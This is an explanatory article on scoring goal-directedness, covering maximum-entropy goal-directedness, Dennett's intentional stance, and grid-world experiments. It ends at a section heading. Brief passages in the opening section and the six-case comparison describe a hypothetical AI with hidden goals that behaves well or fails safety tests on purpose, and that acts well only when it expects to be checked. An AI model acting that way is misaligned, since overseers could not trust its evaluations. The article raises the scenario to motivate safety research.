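# Measuring how goal-directed trained agents and language models are

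## What a goal-directedness score is meant to tell apart

Goal-directedness is the extent to which a system acts to bring about a particular outcome. Philosophers, psychologists and economists have long argued over when it makes sense to attribute a goal to something. AI safety researchers care about the question because many of their worries concern systems that pursue goals nobody meant to give them. Over the past decade, they have proposed several ways to score goal-directedness numerically. They have applied these measures to small agents that move around grids and, more recently, to large language models.

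Suppose that engineers train a neural network to reach a target square in a maze, and it gets there nearly every time. The network could be an *internal optimiser*, which represents outcomes and searches for actions that bring about the ones it favours. Or it could be a *heuristic bundle*, which follows many learned rules, none of which compares outcomes, such as turning around at a dead end or going up if the target is above and the way is clear. Training rewards reaching the target, which both mechanisms do, so success does not show which one the network learned. The engineers cannot find out by reading the source code either, because nobody wrote the mechanism by hand.

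The answer matters because an internal optimiser favours some outcome, which may not be the one its engineers intended. If the target in training was always the brightest square, the network may have learned to seek brightness instead of the target. A capable optimiser could also hide the mismatch. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, point out that a system with misaligned internal goals could behave as its developers wish, or fail a safety test, whenever doing so served those goals. A pure bundle of heuristics can still do harm, since rules that worked in training can fail elsewhere, but it has no favoured outcome, so its good behaviour in tests is not part of a plan to reach one. Real networks may well mix the two, which is one reason to want a score instead of a yes or no.

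### Policies, utility functions and a mouse

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) introduces its method with a small example. A mouse sits in the middle of three squares in a row, and a piece of cheese is equally likely to be in the square to its left or right. The mouse sees where the cheese is and makes one move.

A *policy* is the rule a system uses to pick an action in each situation, and it can be random. The mouse faces two situations (cheese left, cheese right) and has two actions, so it has four non-random policies: always towards the cheese, always away from it, always left, and always right. A random policy might go towards the cheese with probability 0.8.

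A *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the system supposedly favours. MacDermott and colleagues use +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The mouse that always goes towards the cheese averages 1, the highest possible score. The mouse that always goes left averages 0, the same as it would get by flipping a coin.

Longer journeys need a description of how one step leads to the next. A *Markov decision process* (MDP) models a series of choices in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. To specify one, a researcher lists the possible states, the available actions, the probability of each next state, and a *reward function*, which gives the utility received along the way. Arghal and colleagues describe their mazes in this form. Each square is wall, open floor or goal, the agent can move in four directions, and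 a move into a wall leaves it where it was. The agent's next position therefore depends only on its current square and the direction it chooses.

### Dennett's intentional stance

Saying that the mouse is *after* the cheese goes beyond describing its movements. In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) explained when he thought such a claim was justified, and the main score in this field is based on his answer.

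Dennett describes three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. In the physical stance, the observer uses the thing's physical make-up and the laws of physics. In the design stance, the observer ignores those details and assumes that the thing will work as designed. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring this way, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. In the *intentional stance*, the observer treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its place in the world, then what it ought to desire, and predicts that it will act to further those desires based on those beliefs. In chess, this rarely identifies a single move, but it cuts a long list of legal moves down to perhaps half a dozen.

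He then claims that any system for which this strategy yields many reliable predictions is a believer in the fullest sense, and that being a believer involves nothing more. He readily admits that the strategy works a little on clams, thermostats and even lightning.

Robert Nozick objected with a story about Martians who could predict every human movement from physics alone. They would not need to attribute beliefs and desires to humans, so perhaps humans have them only relative to observers with limited powers. Dennett replies that the Martians would miss a real pattern. A person can order 500 shares of General Motors through indefinitely many different finger movements and vocal sounds, and the market responds in the same way to all of them. Dennett holds that adopting the stance is a choice, but that how well it predicts is an objective fact.

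Predictive success can be calculated, so it can serve as a measure of goal-directedness. MacDermott and colleagues do this with maximum-entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which is roughly how much better an observer predicts a system's behaviour by assuming that the system optimises a utility function than by assuming that it acts at random.

However, a goal can fit everything a system has done so far and still give bad predictions once conditions change. According to *Grokking the intentional stance*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, predictions that hold up in new situations need extra assumptions about how the system works inside. The intentional stance was supposed to let the observer predict behavior without knowing those details.

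### Any behaviour maximises something

Every score has to deal with a problem of triviality: for any behaviour at all, there is some utility function that it maximises. The safety researcher Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, gives the construction. Take any policy. Let *h* be the history so far and *a* the next action, and define

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would take action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise.

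The policy receives a reward of 1 at every step, and any policy that departs from it receives less. So the mouse that always goes left perfectly optimises a function that rewards going left. AI Impacts, a research group, gives the example of a creature twitching on the ground, which perfectly maximises the utility of twitching in exactly that way.

Shah's construction shows that an agent can look like a maximiser of expected utility without being goal-directed in the dangerous sense, since a twitching agent also looks like one. Shah was responding to people who inferred dangerous goal-directedness from certain theorems. These theorems suggest that a sufficiently intelligent agent will look like it maximises expected utility, because otherwise some other strategy would beat the one it follows. A common reply to Shah is that developers train AI systems on outcomes, and that this training would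 weed out strange preferences about one's own twitches. This may well be right, but it is an extra premise about training, and it doesn't help someone determine whether a finished system has a goal.

Dennett had already discussed the same difficulty, using a lectern as his example. One could say that the lectern in his lecture room believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, which correctly predicts that it will stay put. Dennett answers that nothing is gained by this prediction, because everyone already knew what the lectern would do and chose the beliefs and desires to fit.

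MacDermott and colleagues deal with the problem by restricting what the utility function can depend on. An analyst can score the mouse using only variables other than its own actions. If the only variable is whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are effectively three possible utility functions: one that favours getting it, one that favours not getting it, and one that values both outcomes equally. None of them predicts the always-left mouse better than chance. MacDermott and colleagues also mention the alternative of allowing any utility function but penalising complicated ones.

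The restriction works, but it makes the result depend on which variables the analyst chooses. The left-hand square might be warm, for example, and the mouse might like warmth. If the analyst adds the mouse's final position to the list of variables, the always-left mouse goes from no measurable goal to a perfect score. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that a score can be misleadingly low if the analyst didn't think to measure what the system is after. They also acknowledge that any policy without randomness gets the maximum score with respect to its own actions, so they think scoring a language model against the text it writes would tell us little.

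### Failure can mean weak skill or a weak goal

The other problem is confusing ability with effort. A mouse that never reaches the cheese may not want it, or may want it very much but be bad at mazes. Arghal and colleagues describe ability as a confounder of behavioural measures because consistent failure may reflect limited ability rather than the absence of a goal.

When the researchers put language models, including leading ones, into mazes that the models could see only in part, the models did badly and kept returning to places they had already been. Either a poor memory for the map or weak goal-directedness could explain this, and the researchers could not easily tell which, so they ran their study in mazes that the model could see in full.

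One response is to allow for incompetence in the model of the goal-seeker. MacDermott and colleagues compare a system's behaviour with model agents at every level of competence, so a clumsy mouse can still score above zero. It scores lower than a skilled mouse with the same goal, though, so ability still affects the score. Another response is to measure ability separately, then measure how much of it the system uses. Capability-conditioned goal-directedness (GD), a score for language models, is based on this idea.

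### What people have asked of a definition

A 2021 review of the alignment literature collected the intuitions that writers kept appealing to, and turned them into five criteria for any proposed definition:

- **A restricted space of goals.** Not every utility function can count as a goal.
- **Explanatory power.** The more goal-directed a system is, the more an explanation by goals should improve on a mechanical one.
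- **Generalisation.** A goal-directed system adapts when its environment changes, and goes on pursuing the same goal.
- **Far-sightedness.** More goal-directed systems pursue goals over longer timescales.
- **The link with competence.** A system needs some minimal ability to reach its goal; beyond that, greater goal-directedness should show up as efficiency, not as a wider range of successes.

These criteria do not all have the same standing. Far-sightedness comes almost entirely from people worried about AI risk, and Dennett's account gives it no special place. The competence criterion seems unreliable as a guide to measurement, because efficiency is partly a matter of skill, so a score that rises with efficiency partly measures the ability it was meant to exclude.

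Some readers also objected to the method, saying the right definition is whichever one, if any, makes the arguments about AI risk valid.

More recent lists overlap with this one. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, divides goal-directed behaviour into intentionality, goal complexity, goal execution, resilience and adaptation. For intentionality, it describes a test by Chiappetta and Mahari that grades, among other things, how stable a system's purpose is. At the lowest level, the system is purely reactive and has no representation of a goal. At the next, it can restate its goal, but others can easily redirect it. The grades are based on behaviour, such as whether the system keeps to its purpose under ambiguity or hostile prompting. But the lowest grade also makes a claim about the system's internals, and a heuristic bundle with rules that are hard enough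 to override could presumably earn a higher one.

### Six comparison cases

Six imagined systems help show what a given score can detect. Each moves around a walled grid with cheese in one square and a warm corner elsewhere, and its task is to reach the cheese by the shortest route.

| Case | What produces its moves | What an observer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Random agent | It picks every move with equal probability | Wandering, with an occasional lucky arrival |
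| Planner | It compares where routes lead on a correct map, and takes the shortest one to the cheese | The shortest route, every time |
| Lookup table | It reads off a stored move for each square, copied from the planner | The shortest route, every time |
| Planner with a mistaken map | It searches as the planner does, but its map puts the cheese in the warm corner | An efficient walk to the warm corner |
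| Able agent that makes little effort | It could find the shortest route, but seldom uses that ability | Detours and unfinished journeys |
| Able agent that pursues another goal | It searches as the planner does, but for warmth | An efficient walk to the warm corner |

The mistaken planner and the warmth-seeker take the same route, but the first does so because of a false belief and the second because of a different desire. An experimenter could tell them apart by correcting the map, since only the mistaken planner would then change course. The warmth-seeker could make this harder by fetching the cheese whenever it expects someone to be checking, which is a simple case of the worry about hidden goals. The low-effort agent can likewise look incompetent until someone measures what it is able to do.

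The planner and the lookup table are the most important pair to tell apart when asking about internal optimisers, and also the hardest. They make identical moves on this grid, so any score calculated from those moves alone must be the same for both, as a later section proves. Moving a wall would reveal which one is the table, because its stored moves would no longer fit the grid.

Dennett argues that rich and versatile behaviour severely constrains what a system can be like inside, and arithmetic supports him in the case of lookup tables. A table for one fixed 15-by-15 grid needs at most 225 entries, but a table for every possible arrangement of walls on that grid would need more than 10^67, which no network stores. Success across many layouts therefore rules out the table. It doesn't rule out the heuristic bundle, because a short rule such as "keep one hand on the wall" gets through a great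 many mazes without comparing any outcomes. Each score in the later sections is judged by which of these six systems it can tell apart.

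## How maximum-entropy goal-directedness is defined and calculated

MacDermott and colleagues turn Dennett's predictive test into a number by using a family of model agents to predict how a system with a given goal would behave. The agents' performance on that goal ranges from the best possible to the worst possible. The MEG score is how much better the best-fitting member of this family predicts the system's behaviour than a uniform random guess does.

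### Choosing the variables

The analyst begins with a causal model, which lists some variables and the direct influences between them. In the mouse example, the variables are the position of the cheese (S), the mouse's move (D), and whether the mouse gets the cheese (T). S influences D because the mouse can see the cheese, and S and D together determine T. A causal model that also gives a probability distribution for each variable given its direct causes is called a *causal Bayesian network*.

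The analyst then picks D as the *decision variable* and T as the *target variable*, and hypothesises that D optimises some utility function of T. The same diagram could also describe a marble that rolls left or right. MEG measures how much the hypothesis helps with prediction.

An earlier method, from *Discovering Agents* by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, gives a yes-or-no answer to whether a causal model contains an agent, and requires the analyst to label some variables as "mechanisms" first. MacDermott and colleagues point out that it finds an agent in the mouse example only if the analyst includes the mechanism variables, although the situation is the same either way. MEG doesn't need those labels and measures the degree of goal-directedness, but the analyst still has to pick D and T.

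### A model agent for every level of skill

A utility function alone predicts only what a perfect agent would do. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8. A perfect cheese-seeker would never turn the wrong way, so a single wrong turn would refute the hypothesis that the mouse is seeking cheese. MacDermott and colleagues therefore want a model agent for every *attainable expected utility*, meaning every average utility that some policy achieves. If the mouse gets +1 for reaching the cheese and −1 for missing it, then a mouse that reaches it with probability *p* averages 2*p* − 1, so the attainable values range from −1 to 1.

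Many policies have the same average, though. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, whether the cheese is on the left or the right, averages 0.6. So does a mouse that always goes towards the cheese when it is on the left and does so 60% of the time when it is on the right.

MacDermott and colleagues choose between them by the *principle of maximum entropy*, which selects the most random distribution that satisfies the constraints. The *entropy* of a choice is the average of −ln(probability of the action taken), measured in *nats* because the logarithm is natural. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 0.69 nats, or one bit. The even-handed mouse has an entropy of 0.50 nats. The lopsided mouse has an entropy of 0 when the cheese is on the left and 0.67 when it is on the right, an average of 0.34. So the even-handed mouse is the model agent for an expected utility of 0.6. The lopsided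 mouse does better when the cheese is on the left, an extra regularity that wanting cheese does not explain.

Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also give a formal argument for the principle, which they describe as a game. An adversary picks any true distribution that fits the constraints, and the forecaster is penalized for giving a low probability to whatever then happens. The maximum-entropy forecast minimizes the expected penalty against this adversary. This makes it a cautious guess, but doesn't show that real goal-seekers make mistakes in this pattern.

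For a single decision, the most random policy always has the same form:

m(d | s) = exp(β · E[U | d, s]) / Σ exp(β · E[U | d′, s])

Here m(d | s) is the probability that the model agent takes action *d* in situation *s*, E[U | d, s] is the expected utility of doing so, and the sum runs over all available actions d′. The *rationality parameter* β sets how strongly the model agent favours better actions, and varying it produces the whole family of model agents. At β = 0 the agent picks each action with equal probability, and as β goes to infinity it takes only the best. When β is negative, it favours worse actions.

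### The formula

MacDermott and colleagues score the predictions with log-probabilities, as is common in machine learning. In slightly simplified notation, their definition is:

MEG(π, U) = max over m in M(U) of E[ Σ ( ln m(d | s) − ln(1/k) ) ]

- π is the policy of the system under study, and U is the utility function that it supposedly optimises.
- M(U) is the set of model agents, one or more for each attainable expected utility.
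- E is the average over what happens when the system itself acts, and the sum runs over all its decisions.
- ln m(d | s) is the log-probability that the model agent gave to the action that the system took. It is 0 for a confident correct prediction and falls without limit as the prediction gets worse.
- k is the number of available actions, so ln(1/k) is the log-probability under a uniform guess.

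For the mouse that goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8, the model agent goes towards it with probability exp(β) / (exp(β) + exp(−β)). Its odds of going towards the cheese are therefore exp(2β) to 1. The best prediction matches the mouse's own odds, which are 0.8 to 0.2, or 4 to 1. So exp(2β) = 4, and β = ln 2, about 0.69. (A coin flip also has an entropy of ln 2 nats, but this is a coincidence of the example.)

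The expected log-probability is then 0.8 · ln 0.8 + 0.2 · ln 0.2 = −0.50. A uniform guess gets ln(1/2) = −0.69. The difference is 0.19 nats, and that is the mouse's MEG. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese is best predicted with β at infinity, where the log-probability is 0, so it scores 0.69. The same calculation for other mice gives:

| Probability of going towards the cheese | Expected utility | Best β | MEG in nats |
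|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | ∞ | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.10 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −0.6 | −0.69 | 0.19 |
| 0 | −1 | −∞ | 0.69 |

The scale is far from linear. The 0.8 mouse has 60% of the perfect mouse's advantage over chance, but only 28% of its score.

MacDermott and colleagues interpret these numbers as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a purely random one. Suppose the mouse gets the cheese in eight of ten trials. That record is 6.9 times as probable under the model agent with β = ln 2 as under coin-flipping, and ln 6.9 is 1.93, or ten times 0.193. Ten successes out of ten would be 1,024 times as probable under the perfect model agent as under coin-flipping. MEG compares the model agent only with random behavior. A mechanical rule such as "follow the smell" might predict the mouse just as well, but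 MEG doesn't include such rules in the comparison. A later section covers scores that do.

### Properties of the score

Multiplying a utility function by a constant, or adding a constant to it, does not change what an agent prefers, so it should not change the score. MEG has this property because the original and transformed utility functions have the same model agents. For example, the most random policy with average utility *u* under U is also the most random policy with average utility 2*u* under 2U. Its β is half as large under 2U, but the policy and its predictions stay the same.

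MEG is never negative, because the uniform policy is always in the family and always gains exactly 0. It is at most the sum of ln k over all decisions, because no log-probability is above 0. A system reaches this ceiling if it follows the only optimal policy. If several policies are optimal, a system that follows one of them scores lower. For example, if two of four directions are optimal, a system that always takes one of those two scores ln 4 − ln 2 = 0.69, while the ceiling is ln 4 = 1.39. This seems right, because the system was more likely to do well by chance.

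The ceiling also grows with the length of the task. Ten moves with four options each allow up to 13.9 nats, twenty times the mouse's maximum. A larger raw score may therefore reflect a higher ceiling rather than a stronger goal, so raw scores from different environments cannot be compared without some adjustment.

The table shows that the mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as the one that always gets it. MacDermott and colleagues defend this in a footnote, arguing that MEG measures how unlikely it is that the system's performance on a utility function is an accident, and that consistent failure is no more accidental than consistent success. They also offer a signed variant, which multiplies the score by −1 if the system does worse than a random policy, so the cheese-avoiding mouse would get −0.69.

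Finally, a system scores zero on any utility that its actions cannot affect. Every policy then has the same expected utility, and the most random of them is the uniform one. The family therefore contains only the uniform policy, which predicts the system's actions no better than a uniform guess.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, criticise this last property. They imagine a mouse in a grid without any cheese, where walking at random is indistinguishable from pursuing cheese. They accept that MEG is 0 there, but 0 is also the highest possible score in that grid, so in their view every behaviour is equally goal-directed towards the cheese. This isn't a serious problem if the score measures evidence, since no behaviour in that grid could provide any, but a mouse that badly wants cheese can still score 0.

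In another of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. They think the verdict depends on what exactly counts as affecting the utility, but the calculation gives the same result either way. MacDermott and colleagues state their result for models with no causal path from decision to utility, but their proof uses only the fact that every policy has the same expected utility, which is also true in the black hole example.

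### The method that MEG adapts

The model agents come from *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers from behaviour a reward function that would explain it. Engineers use it for tasks such as driving, which are easier to demonstrate than to write a reward function for. The problem has no unique solution because many reward functions fit the same behaviour, and a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour.

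Brian Ziebart and colleagues addressed this with maximum entropy. The analyst chooses some features of the situation, records how much of each feature the demonstrator collects on average, and looks for the most random policy that collects the same amounts. Solving this problem produces a weight for each feature, and the analyst treats the weights as a reward function. Gleave and Toyer consider this "(somewhat) justified", because the resulting policy has nearly the same mathematical form as one that plans to maximise that reward.

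The entropy here is *causal* entropy, which counts only the randomness in each action given what the agent could know at the time. Using the entropy of the whole trajectory would also count the environment's randomness, and so favour actions with uncertain outcomes. The method is still in use. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) applies the same principle to games with very large populations of players.

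Ziebart's method finds the reward that best fits an agent's behaviour, while MacDermott and colleagues want to measure how well a given reward fits. They show that putting the utility function straight into Ziebart's formula, which amounts to fixing β at 1, fails because the result depends on the utility function's scale. For a mouse that always goes towards the cheese, the model gives the correct move a probability of 0.88, for a log-probability of −0.13. Doubling the utility function raises the probability to 0.98 and the log-probability to −0.018, so the mouse looks more goal-directed even though its behaviour and preferences haven't changed.

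For the mouse that goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8, the same change instead lowers the log-probability from −0.53 to −0.82. This is worse than the −0.69 of a coin flip, because the sharper model puts too little probability on the mouse's mistakes. In the shortcut, the size of the utility numbers also sets how skilled the mouse is assumed to be. MEG fits β separately, so it gives this mouse 0.19 for either version of the utilities.

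The older method also returns only rewards that are weighted sums of the chosen features. Researchers use it with more complicated rewards, and Gleave and Toyer report that this seems to work well in practice, but the original justification does not apply to them. MEG's only constraint is on expected utility, so the utility function can have any form.

### When the goal is unknown

Often the analyst has no particular utility function in mind. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a content recommender that someone might suspect of influencing its users' preferences, without knowing in which direction. The analyst can then specify a class of utility functions, and MEG is the highest score that any function in the class achieves. Alternatively, the analyst can name only the target variables, and MEG is the highest score over all utility functions of those variables.

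The targets can include things that the system does not control. Suppose that an agent hears "left" or "right" with equal probability and always goes where it is told. If the only target is its final position, it scores zero, because no fixed preference for one side predicts that position better than chance. If the analyst adds the instruction to the targets, one of the possible utility functions rewards a match between instruction and position, and the agent scores the full 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues point out that the goal-directedness of a system that takes instructions can be fully measured only if the instruction is among the targets. This matters for language models because they take instructions.

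Because the measure takes the highest score across utility functions, and each added target variable brings in new utility functions without removing any, adding variables can only raise the score or leave it the same. Two systems' scores are therefore comparable only if the analyst used the same target variables for both.

MacDermott and colleagues also prove a theorem about what they call *pseudo-terminal goals*. Let S now stand for some set of variables that lies between the decisions D and a later target T, such that D gives no further information about T to anyone who already knows S. Then MEG towards S is at least as high as MEG towards T. To prove it, they take any utility function of T and define a new one on S:

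U(s) = Σ P(t | s) · U(t)

This gives each value of S the average utility it leads to. Every policy has the same expected utility under both functions, so every model agent for T is also a model agent for S. The maximum over the family for S therefore cannot be lower than the maximum over the family for T.

An observer doesn't have to follow a system into the distant future. A system that is goal-directed towards the state of the world next week must be at least as goal-directed towards the state of the world tomorrow, provided that the variables for tomorrow capture everything through which the system affects next week. This condition is demanding, because the result is no longer guaranteed if the variables leave out even one route of influence.

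The theorem also means that the highest-scoring goal may not be the one the agent actually has. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether a mouse that runs to the cheese wants that piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. If the mouse's moves affect its hunger only through the cheese, the theorem guarantees that the cheese scores at least as high as relief from hunger, even if the mouse cares only about relief. Telling these goals apart would require changing the environment, for example by offering the mouse a different food.

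### Calculating the score over several moves

When a task takes several moves, the value of an action depends on what the agent will do later. *Soft value iteration* handles this by working backwards from the end. At the last move, the value Q(s, d) of an action is just its expected utility. For earlier moves:

Q(s, d) = E[ u + (1/β) · ln Σ exp(β · Q(s′, d′)) ]

Here *u* is the utility received at this step, s′ is the next state, and the sum runs over the actions available in s′. The expression with the logarithm is a "soft" maximum. It is close to the value of the best next action when β is large, but the values of the other actions also affect it when β is smaller. The model agent picks each action with probability proportional to exp(β · Q(s, d)). MacDermott and colleagues prove that in a Markov decision process, every other policy with the same expected utility is less random than this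 one.

For example, suppose a mouse can move left or right and must make two moves to the right to reach some cheese. It gets 1 for reaching the cheese and 0 otherwise. Take β = 2.2, so that exp(β) = 9. On the square next to the cheese, the exponentials are 9 for right and 1 for left, so the model goes right with probability 9/10, or 0.9. At the start, a move right leads to a square where the exponentials add up to 9 + 1 = 10. A move left puts the cheese out of reach and leads to a square where they add up to 1 + 1 = 2. The model therefore goes right at the start with probability 10/12, or 0.83. This is lower than 0.9 because an agent of this skill may still miss the cheese after a good first move. The model reaches the cheese with probability 0.83 × 0.9 = 0.75, which makes it the right model for a mouse that succeeds three times in four. That mouse has a MEG of 0.55 nats, out of a possible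 1.39.

In practice the analyst doesn't know the best β in advance. The algorithm starts with some value, runs soft value iteration, and then adjusts β by a step in proportion to

(average utility of the system) − (average utility of the model agent).

β goes up if the system does better than the model and down if it does worse. The predictive accuracy is a concave function of β, so it has no false peaks where the search could get stuck. For the original one-move mouse, starting from β = 0 with a step size of 1, β goes to 0.60, 0.66, 0.68 and so on towards 0.69, where the model averages 0.6, like the mouse. For an optimal policy, β grows forever, but the score still converges.

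At β = 0 the model is a uniform guess, so every system starts with a gain of zero. The update rule shows that the slope of the gain at each value of β then depends on the system only through its average utility. Two systems with the same average utility therefore get the same MEG, however differently they behave. For example, the lopsided mouse, which is perfect on the left and mediocre on the right, scores 0.19, the same as the even-handed one. When the utility function is known, MEG thus measures performance on a scale of how hard that performance would be to reach by chance. It adds to an ordinary success rate only through this comparison with chance, or through a search over utility functions that nobody specified.

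When the utility function is unknown, the analyst can represent the candidates with a neural network and adjust its parameters and β together. (The published pseudocode mistakenly starts the update to the network's parameters from β instead of from the parameters themselves.) Using a neural network can create local maxima, so the algorithm may miss the best utility function, and MacDermott and colleagues describe the result as a lower bound.

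The calculation does not require an explicit causal model, but the analyst must be able to run different policies in the environment, because a record of past behaviour is not enough. The system's own behaviour can come from samples, which is convenient for language models, because MEG uses only the actions the system took and not the probabilities it gave them. Arghal and colleagues found that those probabilities are a poor guide because, once a model has finished reasoning, the probability of the action it has settled on approaches 1. They instead counted how often the model chose each action over repeated runs. MacDermott and colleagues warn that MEG may be computationally intractable in large environments, and they tried it only on a small grid.

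The measure is also harder to apply when agents respond to one another. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine two mice after the same cheese, each choosing its move in light of what the other will do. The diagram of influences then contains a loop, which a causal Bayesian network does not allow. Game-theoretic tools can handle such cases, but the computation they require grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. If the other mouse has fixed habits, the analyst can treat it as part of the environment, which removes the loop. That assumption would often be false for AI systems that interact with people or with one another.

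### How much depends on the choice of variables

Adding the warm square to the variables gave the always-left mouse a perfect score. If the target is a system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets a perfect score, because Shah's utility function makes that policy the only optimal one.

A language model scored against its own text can reach a very high total this way. For example, suppose a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and always picks its most probable next token. Each token adds ln 50,000, or 10.8 nats, so an answer of 100 tokens scores about 1,080 nats, whether it is a careful plan or nonsense. The score is informative only if the analyst chooses a target outside the text, such as whether a program passes its tests or whether a user changes their mind.

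The score also depends on how finely the analyst divides up the variables. Suppose a mouse can head in eight directions, only one of which leads to cheese, and always picks the right one. If the analyst records which of the eight directions it took, the mouse scores ln 8, or 2.08 nats. Recording only whether it went towards the cheese is also accurate, but gives a score of ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

MacDermott and colleagues reply that MEG measures the *evidence* that a set of variables provides about goal-directedness, and that a lack of evidence does not necessarily mean a lack of goal-directedness. This is a good answer to misleadingly low scores, since testing the wrong variables can miss a goal the system has. It is less helpful for high scores, because treating 1,080 nats as strong evidence of a goal requires a reason to think that a system could sensibly pursue the target, and the formula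 does not provide one.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that any measurement of agency is relative to a reference frame, which includes the system's boundary, the choice of causal variables and a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful. They count maximum entropy as one of the principles researchers bring in from outside to rule out trivial goals. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, and that such scores only indicate how well a formal model fits a system.

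These critics are right that the analyst chooses the frame. But two analysts who agree on the variables, the actions and the class of utility functions will get the same MEG, apart from errors in the search. Dennett thought predictive success was objective in this sense. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, and it is still worth measuring. However, physicists have exact rules for converting a speed from one frame to another, while Abel and colleagues acknowledge that they don't yet have a mathematical definition of their frames, let alone a conversion rule.

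The choice of target variable affects the scores in the six comparison cases, but no choice described here separates all six agents. If the utility is 1 for reaching the cheese in the fewest possible moves and 0 otherwise, the random agent scores zero, and the planner and the lookup table get the same high score. The planner with the mistaken map and the agent that seeks warmth both score close to zero, because they never reach the cheese and a random agent seldom does either. If the analyst makes the final position the target instead, both get high scores, and the analyst learns that they are heading for the warm corner on purpose, or at least not by chance. Their scores are still identical, so MEG cannot distinguish the false belief from the different desire. The able agent that makes little effort gets the same score for reaching the cheese as a hard-working but clumsy agent with the same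 success rate, because the score depends only on average utility once the utility function is fixed.

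## Maximum-entropy scores for agents in a small grid world

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in a single environment, a grid called CliffWorld, four squares high and ten wide. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right corner. A cliff runs along the top row between the two, so a safe route goes down, across and back up. With probability 0.3, wind carries the agent one square further up than intended. The agent receives +10 on the goal square, −10 on a cliff square and −1 anywhere else.

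CliffWorld comes from the seals toolkit. According to the *seals User Guide*, the toolkit's environments are meant for testing algorithms that learn from user data, for example by inferring a reward function or imitating a demonstrator.

MacDermott and colleagues constructed the CliffWorld policies themselves instead of training a network. Each policy was either optimal for some reward function or an optimal policy with random errors added. In an environment this small, a policy is a table of move probabilities for each square. The agent with the highest score in these experiments is therefore a lookup table in the sense used in the comparison cases, and the results cannot show whether a trained network searches for routes or follows learned rules.

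MacDermott and colleagues calculated two scores. *Known-utility MEG* uses the reward function that the policy was built for. *Unknown-utility MEG* is the highest score found by searching over many utility functions, each of which assigns a number to every square. A small neural network, separate from the agent and with one hidden layer of 256 units, represents these functions. Its starting values are random and affect the result, so the researchers report the mean of several runs.

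### Making the goal easier to reach

In one experiment, the goal region ran for one, two, three or four squares along the top row and the last column. MacDermott and colleagues took an optimal policy for each version and scored it, in nats:

| Length of goal region | Known-utility MEG | Unknown-utility MEG |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
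| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

These scores are much larger than the one-move mouse's 0.69 because the agent makes many decisions. If it has four moves to choose from, each decision adds at most 1.39 nats, so a score of 37.8 requires at least 28 decisions. That score means a typical run of this policy is about 10^16 times as probable under the best model agent as under random moves.

Known-utility MEG is about half as high for the longer goal regions. MacDermott and colleagues explain that when more policies do well on a reward function, doing well on it is weaker evidence of deliberate optimisation. For example, a mouse that faces ten doors and always picks the first scores ln 10, or 2.30 nats, if the cheese is behind that door only. If there is cheese behind each of the first four doors, the mouse would find cheese 40% of the time by chance. The best model agent then spreads its guesses evenly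 over those four doors, and the mouse scores only ln 10 − ln 4, or 0.92 nats.

The same example shows why unknown-utility MEG stays high. The mouse never uses the other three doors, so an analyst who can choose any utility function will choose one that rewards only the first door, which brings the score back up to 2.30. MacDermott and colleagues plotted how much time the optimal policy spends in each square and found that, even with the longest goal region, the policy consistently heads for the same nearby part of the region. A utility function that rewards only that part predicts the policy's moves better than the reward function the policy was built to maximise.

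So the best-scoring utility function is not the agent's actual goal, as with the mouse that cares only about relief from hunger. For the longest goal region, the narrower goal's MEG score is at least 16 nats higher than that of the wider goal, which MacDermott and colleagues built the agent to seek. An experimenter could expose the mistake by blocking off the nearby goal squares. The agent with the wide goal would head for the other goal squares, while an agent with the fitted utility function would have no reason to go there.

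### Problems in the results

With a goal region of length 1, the algorithm's estimate of unknown-utility MEG is 34.3, which is less than the known-utility score of 37.8. The true value must be at least 37.8, because unknown-utility MEG is the maximum over a class of utility functions that includes the true reward function. The class includes it because a layer of 256 units is large enough to give the 40 squares any values. The algorithm gives only a lower bound, and here it must have fallen short of the maximum by at least 3.5 nats on average.

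The shortfall is larger than the 3.3-nat gap between the highest and lowest unknown-utility scores in the table. The scores support the claim that unknown-utility MEG stays high, but not any ranking of the four policies. Reporting the mean also seems wrong, because if every run gives a lower bound, the highest run is the most informative. One of the searches could also start from the known reward function, which would guarantee a score at least as high as that function's.

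Known-utility MEG rises from 16.8 to 18.9 when the goal region grows from three squares to four, although MacDermott and colleagues write that it decreased as the task became easier. Random starting values can't explain the rise, since the known-utility calculation doesn't use any.

One possible explanation is that, for an exactly optimal policy, a task's easiness affects MEG only through ties for the best move, like the tie between the four doors. A move slightly worse than the best doesn't count as a tie, however easy it makes the task. Enlarging a goal can create ties, but it can also break them. If two routes to a goal square are equally good and a new goal square appears on one of them, only that route is still optimal. This might have happened between lengths three and four, but that is a conjecture.

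### Adding random errors

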